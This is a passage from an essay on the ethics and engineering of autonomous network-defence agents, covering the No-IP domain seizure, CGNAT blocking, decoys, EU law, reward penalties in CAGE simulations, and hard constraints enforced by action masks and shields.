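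Microsoft told a Nevada court that two strains of malware were using more than 18,400 No-IP hostnames, the individual names that customers create under No-IP's domains. On 26 June the court gave Microsoft temporary control of 23 domains, which Krebs on Security describes as essentially all of those behind No-IP's free service. Microsoft planned to filter out traffic for the malicious hostnames and send the rest to its proper destination, which meant that requests for the innocent hostnames also depended on Microsoft's servers.

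The takeover reached customers on Monday 30 June. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports that nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working and that 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable. iTnews' *Microsoft criticised for heavy-handed No-IP domain seizure* quotes No-IP's explanation that Microsoft's infrastructure could not handle billions of queries. The Register's *Sorry, chaps! We didn't mean to steamroller legit No-IP users* (2014) carries a statement in which Microsoft blamed a "technical error" and admitted only that "some customers" with uninfected devices had temporarily lost service. Microsoft said the next day that it had fixed the problem, but No-IP maintained that its users were still offline.

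If Microsoft's count of malicious hostnames and No-IP's count of failures are both right, about 270 hostnames went down for each malicious one. A No-IP spokesperson gave a ratio of 2,000 to one, based on some 2,000 bad sites and four million taken down. No-IP had an interest in reporting a high total, but Microsoft's statements gave no alternative.

Microsoft began returning the domains two days after the takeover, according to the EFF, a digital-rights group. The companies settled on 9 July. Their joint statement, in No-IP's *Vitalwerks and Microsoft Reach Settlement*, says they agreed to permanently disable the malware's hostnames. It also says that some customers had outages and that Microsoft regretted the inconvenience. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not been knowingly involved.

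Under Himma's conditions, the difficult question is whether Microsoft had another way. The EFF criticised Microsoft for not notifying Vitalwerks or its users, and according to the joint statement, Vitalwerks took immediate corrective action once it saw the evidence. A confidential request might therefore have got the malicious hostnames disabled without diverting anyone else's traffic. Microsoft could answer that the malware had escaped Vitalwerks' own checks and that a leak would have given the criminals time to move. A reader's comment at the SANS Internet Storm Center quotes Microsoft's court filing as arguing that Vitalwerks would "suffer no harm", since it earned no known income from the free service. If the quotation is accurate, Microsoft based that argument on Vitalwerks' revenue, although most of the people at risk were its users.

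An agent that redirects traffic could repeat the mistake in seconds. Sending the ward server's traffic through a filter causes 5 units of harm if the filter works, but 40 if it collapses under the load and the nurses lose their charts. A one-in-five chance of collapse raises the expected harm from 5 to 12. The agent should therefore confirm that the filter has spare capacity before using it, and then monitor whether legitimate requests are still arriving.

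### Shared addresses and unequal errors

Thousands of people may be using a single internet address, so blocking it is an imprecise way to stop one attacker. The older addressing system, IPv4, has only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had exhausted their unallocated pools by the early 2010s. Many internet providers therefore use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts many subscribers behind one public address. If one subscriber's infected phone attacks a website and the website blocks the address, everyone else behind it loses the site too.

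Suppose that 1,000 of the hospital's patients reach its appointments page through one shared address, and that losing the page does each of them 0.05 units of harm. An attack from that address would do 10 units of harm. Blocking an address with a single user would be proportionate if the probability of an attack exceeded 0.5 per cent. Blocking the shared address does 50 units of harm, so it would be disproportionate even if the attack were certain. An agent that counts each blocked address as one disruption would treat both cases the same. Denning and Strawser consider network owners who agree to block an address that sends both hostile and legitimate traffic. They suggest that it may be better to block only the hostile traffic or to work with the address's owner.

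To do that, the defender first has to know which addresses people share. Internet providers do not generally publish this, so Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to infer it. Their study, *One IP address, many users*, was published in October 2025 by Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. They started with addresses whose type they could establish from other evidence. To find CGNAT addresses, they traced routes from more than 9,000 volunteer measurement devices, looking for the extra layer of translation that CGNAT adds. They also searched public address records for labels such as "cgnat", and checked those labels against customer and market reports because such records go out of date. For virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies, which also put many users behind one address, they used public directories and subscribed to services themselves. This gave them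 over 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses and nearly 900,000 addresses that belonged to single subscribers.

The researchers then trained the classifier to distinguish the groups using a 1 per cent sample of web requests. A crowd sharing one address tends to use many kinds of device and visit unrelated sites, whereas a machine scanning the internet may send just as many requests but with little variety. They used 70 per cent of the data for training and the rest for testing, and kept neighbouring addresses in the same set so that the classifier could not score well just by recognising a neighbourhood. It was right 98 per cent of the time, and most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses that it mistook for CGNAT. This score measures agreement with the researchers' labels, so it would not reflect any errors in those labels.

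Shared addresses were no more suspicious than others. Cloudflare attributed a median of 4.8 per cent of requests from CGNAT addresses to bots, against 4.7 per cent for other addresses. The mean was lower for CGNAT addresses, at 7 per cent against 13.1, because some of the others sent only bot traffic. Yet Cloudflare's customers rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as others. Giotsas and Fayed think this is probably because many legitimate users sharing an address together trigger rules that website owners designed for one user. Cloudflare's own bot detection did not show the same bias, so customers' rules probably caused it.

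These errors are likely to affect poorer countries most. Registries gave the largest blocks of addresses to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago, and the study found heavy reliance on CGNAT in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. African addresses also had more distinct devices and browsers behind them. However, the study did not measure how often websites block users in each country, so the extent of the inequality is an inference. In slides for the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025), the same project concludes that people do not choose CGNAT and should not be punished for it.

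Choice matters here because someone blocked for using a VPN can turn it off, while a CGNAT subscriber may not even know why a page has stopped loading. The argument that everyone should accept some mistaken blocks because everyone gains from security is fair if the mistakes fall more or less at random. It is weaker if the same subscribers are repeatedly blocked by mistake, because they bear the disruption involved in protecting people who are seldom blocked. An agent with a low average error rate can still treat those subscribers unjustly. Its operator should therefore count the people affected as well as the addresses, compare error rates between groups, and consider a cap on the disruption to any one tenant.

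### What filters and decoys can see

Redirecting traffic can also wrong people whose service never stops. The operator of a filtering centre sees which addresses contact the hospital, when, and how much data they exchange, even if it cannot read the content. To catch an attack hidden inside an encrypted request, the operator usually has to decrypt the request, and may then be able to see which patient's chart a nurse opened. The Coreflood operation was more restrained, as its replacement servers recorded the addresses of infected computers but did not collect their contents. The operator of the hospital's filter could likewise keep only what it needs to identify an attack and quickly delete the rest.

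Decoys raise fewer privacy problems as long as they only wait to be contacted. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) point out in *InferD* that a honeypot, or decoy, does no real work for its owner, so any contact with it counts as evidence. Their honeypot imitates servers that run AI models. It records the requests, passwords and code that visitors submit, and answers with prepared replies. It never runs visitors' code or discloses their real addresses, and the operating system blocks its outgoing traffic so that an intruder cannot use it to attack others. In an early deployment, it captured a program for stealing cloud passwords, sent from three sources, without running it.

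Bait inside a network can be just as selective. Denning and Strawser describe how Georgia's government dealt with a hacker who had spent months stealing its documents. Officials let him infect one of their computers and left spyware on it in a file named as a Georgian-NATO agreement. When he stole and opened the file, the spyware switched on his webcam. Denning and Strawser argue that he was complicit in his own exposure, since the file could affect him only after he broke in and took it. An intruder has a weak claim to honest treatment from the people he is stealing from, and nobody else had a reason to open the file.

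Sending live traffic to a decoy removes both these safeguards. If the agent redirected every session that had a 16 per cent chance of being hostile, about 84 of every 100 people in the decoy would be legitimate users. Contact with the decoy would no longer be good evidence of an attack. The defender would also be deceiving legitimate users and recording their passwords, although they had done nothing to forfeit their claim to honest treatment. If the defender sent them there to make the decoy look busy and convincing, it would be using them as a means, which the doctrine of double effect forbids.

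On a hospital ward, a decoy could be more dangerous than an outage. A nurse who sees an error message knows to look for a paper copy, but one who sees an invented medication chart may act on it. If a session might belong to a member of staff, an agent should therefore never send it to a decoy of a clinical system. Blocking the session and showing a plain message would delay the nurse but would not give her false information.

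### What EU law requires

Article 3(3) of the EU's Open Internet Regulation (2015/2120) requires companies that provide internet access to treat all traffic equally. It allows them to block, slow or interfere with particular content, applications or services for a few purposes, including preserving the integrity and security of the network, the services provided over it and users' equipment. They may do so only to the extent and for as long as necessary, so an internet provider's agent must lift a block once the threat has passed. Article 3(4) adds that any processing of personal data for traffic management must be necessary and proportionate.

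The regulation would do little to protect most of the people in the examples above, because it governs internet access. It does not normally apply when a cloud provider isolates a tenant's server or a website blocks a shared address. A CGNAT subscriber is therefore better protected against interference by her internet provider than against being blocked by websites.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more widely, because network addresses and logs often relate to identifiable people. Recital 49 recognises network security, including stopping denial-of-service attacks, as a legitimate interest for processing personal data if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Under Article 6(1)(f), the interests and rights of the people concerned can still override that interest. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks,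 so a public hospital would need another legal basis. Health data require a further justification under Article 9. If a filtering centre handles the data on the hospital's behalf, Article 28 requires a contract that binds it to the hospital's instructions.

Data protection law can also count against isolation. Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data, which includes keeping the systems that process it available and resilient, and being able to restore access promptly after an incident. If an agent isolates a hospital's medication charts to keep intruders out, it protects the charts' confidentiality but may also stop nurses from reading them, and the hospital has to protect both confidentiality and availability.

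The EU AI Act places its heavier duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55 explains that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components, although a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre may. An agent that only defends a cloud network would therefore normally fall outside this category, though a recital guides interpretation of the law and creates no separate rule. An agent with another function, such as controlling a medical device, could still be high-risk on other grounds. The exclusion depends on a component's intended purpose, but an agent meant only for cybersecurity could still endanger patients by mistakenly isolating a hospital ward's server. The same recital gives danger to health as a reason for treating safety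 components as high-risk.

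## Putting a price on disruption in the agent's objective

A law can require a block to be necessary and proportionate, but an agent that learns by reinforcement responds only to its total reward over an episode, which is one complete run of the exercise. To discourage the agent from cutting people off, designers subtract points when users lose service. They must decide how many points to subtract for an hour of lost service compared with, say, a stolen file. The number they put in the code reflects a moral judgement about whose losses matter and how much.

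The simplest version of the objective is

reward = *B* − *wD*,

where *B* is the security benefit of an action, *D* is the disruption it causes and *w* is the weight on disruption. If *B* and *D* are both in units of harm, a weight of 1 treats harm prevented and harm caused alike, and a weight of 2 requires an action to prevent twice the harm it causes.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the ward server is compromised. As before, isolating it would avert 100 units of harm from a real intrusion and cost the ward 40, while filtering its traffic would avert 50 and cost 5. The expected rewards are:

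| Weight *w* | Isolate | Filter | Leave connected | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 37.5 | 0 | Isolate |
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 0 | Isolate |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 0 | Filter |
| 10 | −320 | −10 | 0 | Leave connected |

The evidence of an intrusion is the same in every row. The agent switches from isolation to the filter when *w* passes about 1.14, and it stops intervening when *w* passes 8. A designer who raises the weight from 1 to 2 because the agent disconnects too many office laptops also switches the ward from isolation to the filter. Finding out how a trained agent weighs an outage requires reading the reward code or testing the agent.

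### Prices in the CAGE Challenges

The CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenges are public competitions in which entrants train software to defend a simulated network. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership, runs them on the CybORG simulator. In the second challenge, released in 2022, the defender loses points every turn for each machine on which the attacker has privileged access, and more for valuable machines. According to *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025), restoring a machine to a clean state is the only defensive action that itself loses the defender points. The scoring has no separate penalty for leaving users unable to work.

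The fourth challenge, released in 2024, does simulate those users. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a fictional country, Florin, that flies reconnaissance drones from a military base, and a rival, Guilder, that attacks the base's network. Five agents each defend part of the network. They can investigate a machine, remove malicious programs, plant a decoy or restore the machine. They can also use BlockTraffic to stop traffic between their own zone and another, and AllowTraffic to reopen the route. An episode lasts 500 steps, of which blocking traffic takes one and restoring a machine takes five.

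Programs called green agents simulate ordinary users. The one on each machine either works locally or tries to reach a service that the current mission's rules allow it to use. The defender loses points if a green agent cannot do this, whether the attacker has damaged something, the defender is restoring the machine or the defender has blocked the route. Green agents also set off false alarms and occasionally let the attacker in by opening a phishing email. According to *2 Agents*, an official CAGE Challenge tutorial, most of the reward comes from how the defender's action or inaction affects these users. The defender therefore loses no points for blocking a connection that no green agent needs, but keeps losing points for as long as green agents try to use a blocked one.

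The penalties depend on the user's zone and on the phase of the mission. In the first phase every mission has the same low priority. After that, two deployed networks, A and B, take turns at carrying out an active mission. The table gives the points lost in the first phase and, after the arrow, while mission A is active:

| Zone | User's local work fails | User cannot reach a service | Attacker disrupts a service, or user reaches a compromised one |
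|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Contractors | 0 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 3 |
| Operational Zone A | 1 → 10 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 10 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Operational Zone B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Internet | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

These penalties weight disruption to people by how useful they are to the current mission. When mission A starts, the penalty for a failed task in Operational Zone A rises to ten times that at headquarters, and equals the penalty for a successful attack in the same zone. The contractors, whose network controls the drones, have the largest penalty for service failures in the first phase, but no penalty for failures once a mission is active. The internet has a penalty of zero throughout, although TTCP lists access to Florin's public services among the defender's general priorities.

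A zero in the table can change what the agent does. The attacker always keeps a foothold in the contractors' network, so the agent at headquarters has good reason to block traffic from that network. During a mission, the agent loses no points for the contractors' own failed requests, so the block lowers its score only when users at headquarters need something from the contractors.

The weights suit the people who made them, most of whom work for defence laboratories in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues present the environment as a test of whether teams of learning agents can defend a large network. A base commander may be entitled to rank the base's staff by their value to a mission, but a cloud provider has no such authority over a hospital's patients. If the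 provider's designers kept the zero weight for the internet, disrupting patients who book appointments from home would carry no penalty.

### A charge missing from the published tables

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator also deducts one point every time a defender orders a restore, even when the simulator discards the order because the defender is still busy with an earlier action. The published reward tables omit this deduction, which a note in the code describes as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime.

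Rice and his co-authors ran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison, for 100 episodes each. KEEP ordered about 77 restores per episode and H-MARL about 37. The penalty for restoring machines made up 41.4 per cent of KEEP's total loss and about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders, so most of H-MARL's lead came from a penalty that somebody had set. This doesn't prove that KEEP restores machines too often, since these figures cannot show how many of the restores were needed.

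How much a fixed penalty matters also depends on the attacker. When Rice and colleagues substituted a more destructive attacker, KEEP's total loss rose about sixfold and the penalty for restore actions fell to 6.6 per cent of that loss. A penalty tuned against mild attacks may therefore hardly matter in a severe one, when the agent is most likely to take drastic action.

### Pricing isolation directly

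The second CAGE Challenge had no action for disconnecting a machine. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added three actions to it in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*. Patch makes an attack on a machine less likely to succeed, Isolate disconnects the machine from the network, and Unisolate reconnects it. The attacker cannot act from or against an isolated machine, but it keeps its access and can use it again once the machine is reconnected, unless the defender has cleaned the machine. In this simulation, isolation alone therefore only delays the attacker.

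The simulator deducts 0.2 points for isolating a user's computer, 0.4 for an enterprise server, and 0.5 for the operational server, which is the attacker's final target. Tholl (2025) explains in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, the thesis behind the study, that the deduction repeats at every step while the machine is isolated, so that the agent does not shut down large parts of the network.

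Tholl describes setting these numbers by tuning the actions until each was useful but none dominated. They do not come from measurements of what users lose. At first, the agent learned to patch the same server repeatedly, so Tholl made attacks wear down a patch faster than the agent could renew it. Tholl then set the penalties for isolation similarly. This is a sensible way to design a training exercise, but it makes the penalty for an outage depend on what else the agent can do.

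The charges still reflect a judgement about which harms are worse. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) lists the original challenge's penalties as 0.1 points when the attacker has access to a user's computer and 1 point for an enterprise server. The charge for cutting off a user's computer is therefore twice the penalty for letting an attacker control it, while the charge for cutting off an enterprise server is less than half the corresponding penalty. An agent would therefore isolate a user's computer mainly to protect the servers behind it.

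Tholl and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, PPO with 162 combinations of settings and DQN with 486. PPO did better, with a best average score of −48 against DQN's −108. After more tuning, they trained PPO ten times in the original simulation and ten times in the extended one, and it learned about equally good policies in both. The new actions therefore don't prevent an agent from learning. But the comparison uses total reward, which doesn't measure how long the agent left users disconnected. The attacker and defender also still take turns, unlike in a real network.

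### Changing the balance after training

A single fixed weight on disruption cannot reflect how a hospital's needs change during the day. Losing the charts matters more during a medicine round than at three in the morning, when nurses may need them less often. O'Driscoll's team, at the British company Roke Manor Research, therefore trained agents with two separate scores. The first was the original security score from the second CAGE Challenge, including its penalty for restoring machines. The second counted how many services a simulated user could reach on a randomly chosen machine. The team also enlarged the network from five user computers to nine and from three enterprise servers to six, because the original had been too easy for the agent.

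Policies were trained at eleven balances between security and service, with the weight on service rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Up to 0.2, the policies performed much the same. Between 0.3 and 0.6, users gained a lot of access while intrusions got only slightly worse. Above 0.6, security deteriorated sharply and users gained little. With all the weight on service, the attacker disrupted the operational server. A designer who had settled on 0.2 without testing higher weights would therefore have denied users a great deal of service for very little extra security.

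An operator can change the balance between security and service in a running system by switching between these policies. O'Driscoll and colleagues did so halfway through a 512-step episode, and the results changed accordingly. However, each balance needs its own policy, which took about four hours to train, and the number of policies grows quickly with the number of objectives. The team also tried a single network that was meant to accept new targets for security and service after training. They gave it eleven pairs of targets, but it usually produced about the same results, with wide variation between runs. They suspect the cause was randomness in the simulated users and attacker, because the method cannot separate the effect of a good action from luck.

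The hospital could switch between policies, favouring service during medicine rounds and security when staff have printed the charts. But whoever can switch policies can also reduce the patients' protection without retraining the agent. If the provider chose the policy, it could favour security whenever its own systems were at risk. The hospital should therefore choose the balance between service and security for its own servers, or at least receive a record of every change.

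### A one-off charge for a lasting outage

A designer charges an agent 5 points for isolating a machine, but each step offline really costs the machine's users 1 unit of harm. The episode lasts 100 steps. For the first ten, an intruder would do 3 units of harm per step if the machine were connected. Staff then remove the intruder, and the remaining risk of staying connected is 0.2 units per step. The two charging methods give these totals:

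| | One-off charge of 5 | Charge of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate for 10 steps, then reconnect | 30 − 5 = 25 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Isolate for all 100 steps | 48 − 5 = 43 | 48 − 100 = −52 |

Under the one-off charge, the agent learns to leave the machine isolated. After the initial 5-point deduction, every further step offline adds a little security and doesn't reduce the agent's reward, while users keep losing 1 unit per step. Even with no remaining risk, the agent would have no reason to reconnect the machine. With the charge per step, its reward matches the real balance of harms, and it reconnects the machine after ten steps.

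Penalising disruption at every step, however, requires the simulation or monitoring system to detect who is losing service at each moment. If a designer extended Du and Kiekintveld's penalty for isolating machines with active sessions to every step, the penalty might stop as soon as isolation ended the sessions, and it would miss a nurse who tried to log in ten minutes later. The CAGE 4 method, which deducts points whenever a user tries to work and fails, would count her failed login, but a live system would have to detect attempts that never reached the server.

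A penalty for each step a machine is disconnected can also lead the agent to reconnect it too soon. In Tholl's simulation, reconnecting a machine before cleaning it returns it to the intruder. The agent may also disconnect and reconnect a machine repeatedly, because ten short interruptions incur the same penalty as one outage ten times as long, even though a nurse has to log in again after each one. Keeping a small one-off penalty for each disconnection as well discourages this.

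The repair can also fail because of discounting, the common practice of counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. Tholl and colleagues' best DQN setting multiplied a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. At that rate, a penalty of 1 unit per step for 100 steps counts as only about 10 units. This matters most when an agent cannot quickly reverse its decision, for example because an engineer has to rebuild the machine first. The agent would then weigh the intruder's immediate harm against about a tenth of the full penalty for a 100-step outage.

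### When the smaller tenant always loses

Two law firms, one with 40 users and the other with 400, rent servers from the same cloud provider. An attack depends on traffic between them, so the provider's agent can stop it by disconnecting either firm for an hour. The agent minimises the number of users affected, so it disconnects the smaller firm. This choice is easy to defend for a single attack, because 360 fewer people lose an hour's work.

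But the agent will make the same choice every time. After ten such attacks, the smaller firm has been offline for ten hours and the larger one has lost nothing, though the defence protected both. Better security would not help the smaller firm, since the agent chooses which firm to take offline by size. The agent's objective counts only the total number of users affected, so who lost service last time has no effect on the choice.

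A cap on each tenant's loss changes the pattern. Over the ten attacks, the results would be:

| Cap per tenant | Smaller firm offline | Larger firm offline | User-hours lost to isolation | Attacks the agent cannot stop by isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 0 hours | 400 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours | 1,840 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours | 1,320 | 4 |

The six-hour cap spreads disruption more evenly among tenants but adds 1,440 user-hours to the total. The three-hour cap has a lower total only because that figure excludes the harm from the last four attacks, which the provider must stop in some other way or let through. A strict cap therefore limits how much the agent can disrupt any one tenant, but it may leave all tenants exposed to attackers.

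A cap in hours also treats an hour offline as equally bad for everyone. If the larger tenant were a hospital, the six-hour cap would make the agent disconnect its wards to prevent a law firm from losing email for a seventh hour. The provider should instead cap the harm to each tenant, although it would then have to estimate that harm. The agent must also be able to observe each tenant's losses so far, or it cannot learn to take them into account. Tholl and colleagues similarly had to add each machine's isolation status to the information their agent received.

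Designers who find a cap too abrupt can instead increase the weight on disrupting a tenant as its losses accumulate. If each hour a firm loses doubles the weight on its next one, the smaller firm's users count as 40, 80, 160 and 320 in the first four attacks. In the fifth they count as 640, so the agent disconnects the larger firm. The agent can still isolate a tenant that has already lost many hours if the alternative is bad enough.

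### What a price cannot protect

Penalties are most useful when the agent is uncertain and harms vary in severity. A rule against disconnecting the ward server applies equally whether the chance of an intrusion is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, and whether the outage would last ten seconds or ten hours. A rule against harming patients does not help the agent choose if both the outage and the intruder would harm them. With a penalty, the agent can compare its options in these cases and choose the least harmful, even in situations its designers never considered. If the designers publish the penalty, the hospital can also dispute the figure.

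An agent may learn restraint without detailed penalties for disruption. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) object that elaborate reward schemes draw "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences" between actions and the state of a network. They compared such schemes with simpler ones in two simulators, training 25 agents with each scheme and testing each agent for 1,000 episodes. In one simulator, the best scheme gave a point for each step on which no machine was compromised and deducted one when all were. Agents trained with it suffered fewer compromises on average than those trained with detailed penalties. Bates and colleagues also found that simple rewards could lead agents to use disruptive actions sparingly without penalising those actions. However, their main score counts compromised machines, so it does not show whether users kept more of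 their service. An agent that rarely needs to restore a machine may also still choose badly when it has to cut someone off.

The main moral objection to penalties is that they let a large enough benefit justify any harm. Raising the weight does not solve this. At a weight of 100, isolating the ward server carries a penalty of 4,000 units, but an attack that would delay half a million people, at 0.01 units of harm each, counts for 5,000. If isolation were certain to stop the attack, the agent would still cut off the patients' charts to spare everyone else a trivial delay. Isolating an office laptop would carry a penalty of 100 units, as much as the most harm it could avert, so the agent would gain nothing by isolating even a laptop that was certainly under an intruder's control. A separate, higher weight for patients would let the agent defend laptops again, but a large enough benefit to others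 could still outweigh patients' injuries.

A supporter of penalties can reply that hospitals already accept small risks to patients for other benefits. If no benefit could justify a risk to a patient, the agent could not disconnect any clinical machine, even for a second. This is a good reason to penalise small risks rather than forbid them, but it does not show that a provider may knowingly cause a serious injury because enough other people would each gain a little.

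Even a very large penalty does not guarantee that the agent will avoid an action, because a penalty usually affects the policy only during training. Once in use, such a policy chooses an action without calculating the penalty first. Training with the same penalties can also produce defenders of very different quality. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with the same reward and different random starting points, the average scores ranged from −317 to −190. A designer who wants to rule out an action therefore needs a limit that no reward can outweigh and a separate component to enforce it.

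## Rules the agent cannot override

A hard constraint is a condition that the agent's actions must meet, whatever the benefit of breaking it. Suppose the bedside monitors on the hospital ward send patients' heart rates and oxygen levels to the ward server, which sounds an alarm at the nurses' station when a reading becomes dangerous. If the server stops receiving readings, a patient could die before anyone looks in. The hospital and its cloud provider might therefore agree that the agent must never disconnect the ward server from the monitors.

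### Limits on what the agent may do

The philosopher Robert Nozick used "side constraint" to mean a limit on what people may do in pursuit of their goals, rather than another goal. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) tests whether a moral theory contains such a constraint by asking whether it would tell people to do a forbidden thing once to prevent several more cases of it. Suppose an intruder is about to disconnect the monitors on five hospital wards, and the agent can prevent this only by disconnecting the monitors on a sixth. An agent that minimised disconnections would disconnect the sixth ward's monitors, but an agent under a side constraint against disconnecting monitors would not.

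A rule that forbids the agent to disconnect the patient monitors on one ward, even to stop an intruder from disconnecting those on five others, can seem perverse because more patients end up without monitors. The usual defence is that the patients on the one ward have a claim not to be disconnected, however many others the agent could protect. A more practical defence is that the agent would certainly disconnect the one ward, whereas the loss of the other five is only a prediction, and agents often make wrong predictions about intruders. Both defences are less convincing if the intruder threatens five hundred wards, and many people who accept such rules would make an exception to prevent a catastrophe. A designer who wants that exception has to write it into the rule beforehand.

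The wording also determines whose actions the rule covers. "The agent never disconnects the monitors" limits only the agent, whereas "The monitors always stay connected" requires an outcome, so the agent may also have to stop an intruder from disconnecting them. Only the first is a side constraint in Nozick's sense, but engineers often use the second.

### Masking forbidden actions

The simplest way to enforce a hard constraint is to remove forbidden actions from the agent's options. A trained policy scores each available action and converts the scores into probabilities. If isolating the ward server scores 2, filtering its traffic scores 1 and waiting scores 0, a standard conversion gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A mask adds a large negative number to the score for isolation before the conversion. The probability of isolation falls to practically zero, and the probabilities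 of filtering and waiting rise to about 73 and 27 per cent.

Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, trained a defender using action masks, which block certain actions. It protected a simulated ship whose propulsion and cooling systems were under attack. The defender could contain a machine, clean it of infection, restore it or wait. With advice from a cybersecurity expert, they wrote five masks. The defender could not contain or clean a machine without an alert, contain one twice, clean or restore one before containing it, restore a critical machine that was still running, or give a machine a new command while an earlier one was in progress.

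In the hardest setting, each machine had a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm at every step, and a quarter of the defender's actions failed. Masking raised the average score from −2.791 to −0.743, while a fixed playbook scored −1.895. Masking also shortened training, because the defender did not waste time on pointless actions. But Wilson and colleagues designed these masks for efficiency and leave masks based on safety to future work. The ban on containing a machine without an alert gives healthy machines some protection, but not much, because a healthy machine has a 78 per cent chance of at least one false alarm during a full 50-step episode if the alarms are independent.

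Wilson and colleagues point out that a policy trained with masks also needs them once deployed. If a mask prevented the policy from ever disconnecting the monitors in training, the policy has had no chance to learn that doing so is bad. If an engineer then left the mask out of a software update, the policy might disconnect the monitors at the first alarm.

Even a working mask blocks only the actions it lists, whereas the rule about the monitors forbids disconnecting them by any means. The agent could disconnect them by isolating the server, blocking their network segment, restarting a switch or suspending the hospital's tenancy, and the designer has to find and mask all of these. Some actions are also harmful only in combination. If two cables connect the monitors to the server, the agent can safely disable either one, but not both.

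### Shields that look ahead

A shield is a separate component that removes or replaces actions that would break a stated safety condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning and explains them with the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before it reaches the edge, so a shield must keep the car out of every position from which it can no longer stop. In the ward, if an intruder could take down one of the two cables, a shield would stop the agent from disabling the other, even though the monitors would still be connected right afterwards.

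Engineers compute the shield in advance from the safety condition and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues want the shield to interfere as little as possible, so that the agent remains free to choose among safe actions. When a shield replaces an action during training, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises basing the agent's value estimates on the action that was carried out. Otherwise, if the shield replaced isolation with filtering, the agent could attribute the results of filtering to isolation.

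In a real network, almost every action has some chance of going wrong, so a shield that required certainty might leave the agent with nothing to do. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe shields that allow an action if its risk does not exceed a set bound. The risk of an action *a* in a state *s* is

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *m*(*s*′),

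where *P* is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, and *m*(*s*′) is the lowest probability of later reaching a forbidden state that any policy could achieve from there. In other words, the calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. Their code example looks 15 steps ahead and sets the bound at 0.05.

For the ward, the forbidden state is one in which the monitors cannot reach the server. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

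| Proposed action | What could go wrong | Risk | Allowed at 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the server's traffic | 10% chance of overload, then 20% chance that the agent cannot remove the filter in time | 2% | Yes |
| Restart a shared switch | 30% chance that it fails to restart, then 50% chance that the backup link fails | 15% | No |
| Suspend the tenancy | The monitors certainly lose the server | 100% | No |
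| Keep watching | 20% chance that the intruder reaches the monitors' link, then 40% chance that the agent cannot save it | 8% | No |

The shield blocks waiting because an intruder might disconnect the monitors. If the designer had counted only disconnections that the agent caused, waiting would be treated as risk-free and the shield would allow it. A shield that guards against an outcome, whoever causes it, may therefore require the agent to intervene even if that harms other people. A side constraint, which limits only the agent's own actions, would let it wait.

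If every action exceeds the bound, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows those with the lowest risk. This keeps the agent working, but the bound no longer applies when the patients are in most danger. The agent might then take an action with a 30 per cent risk because all the others were worse. The hospital should know about this exception before it accepts a promise of "at most 5 per cent" risk.

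The guarantee also depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues require a simplified model to be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything the real environment could do. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that building one can take considerable effort and expertise. The software must also match the agent's observations to the right state of the model, which is difficult when the agent sees only alerts and not the intruder. If an engineer moved the monitors to another switch and nobody updated the model, the shield would keep protecting the old connection.

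*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates its model from new data. This helps when the network changes, but exploration can conflict with safety because the agent may have to try actions outside the allowed set to learn what they do. A hospital could let the agent explore in a copy of its network, but not on a ward with patients.

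### Checking each action with logic

Another approach is to write the rule as a logical statement and check every proposed action against it. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that determines whether any set of values meets a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. For the ward, the values would be firewall settings, and the conditions might be that every monitor can reach the server and that the server cannot reach the internet. If the agent proposes to isolate the server, the solver either finds settings that do so without cutting off the monitors or proves that none exist.

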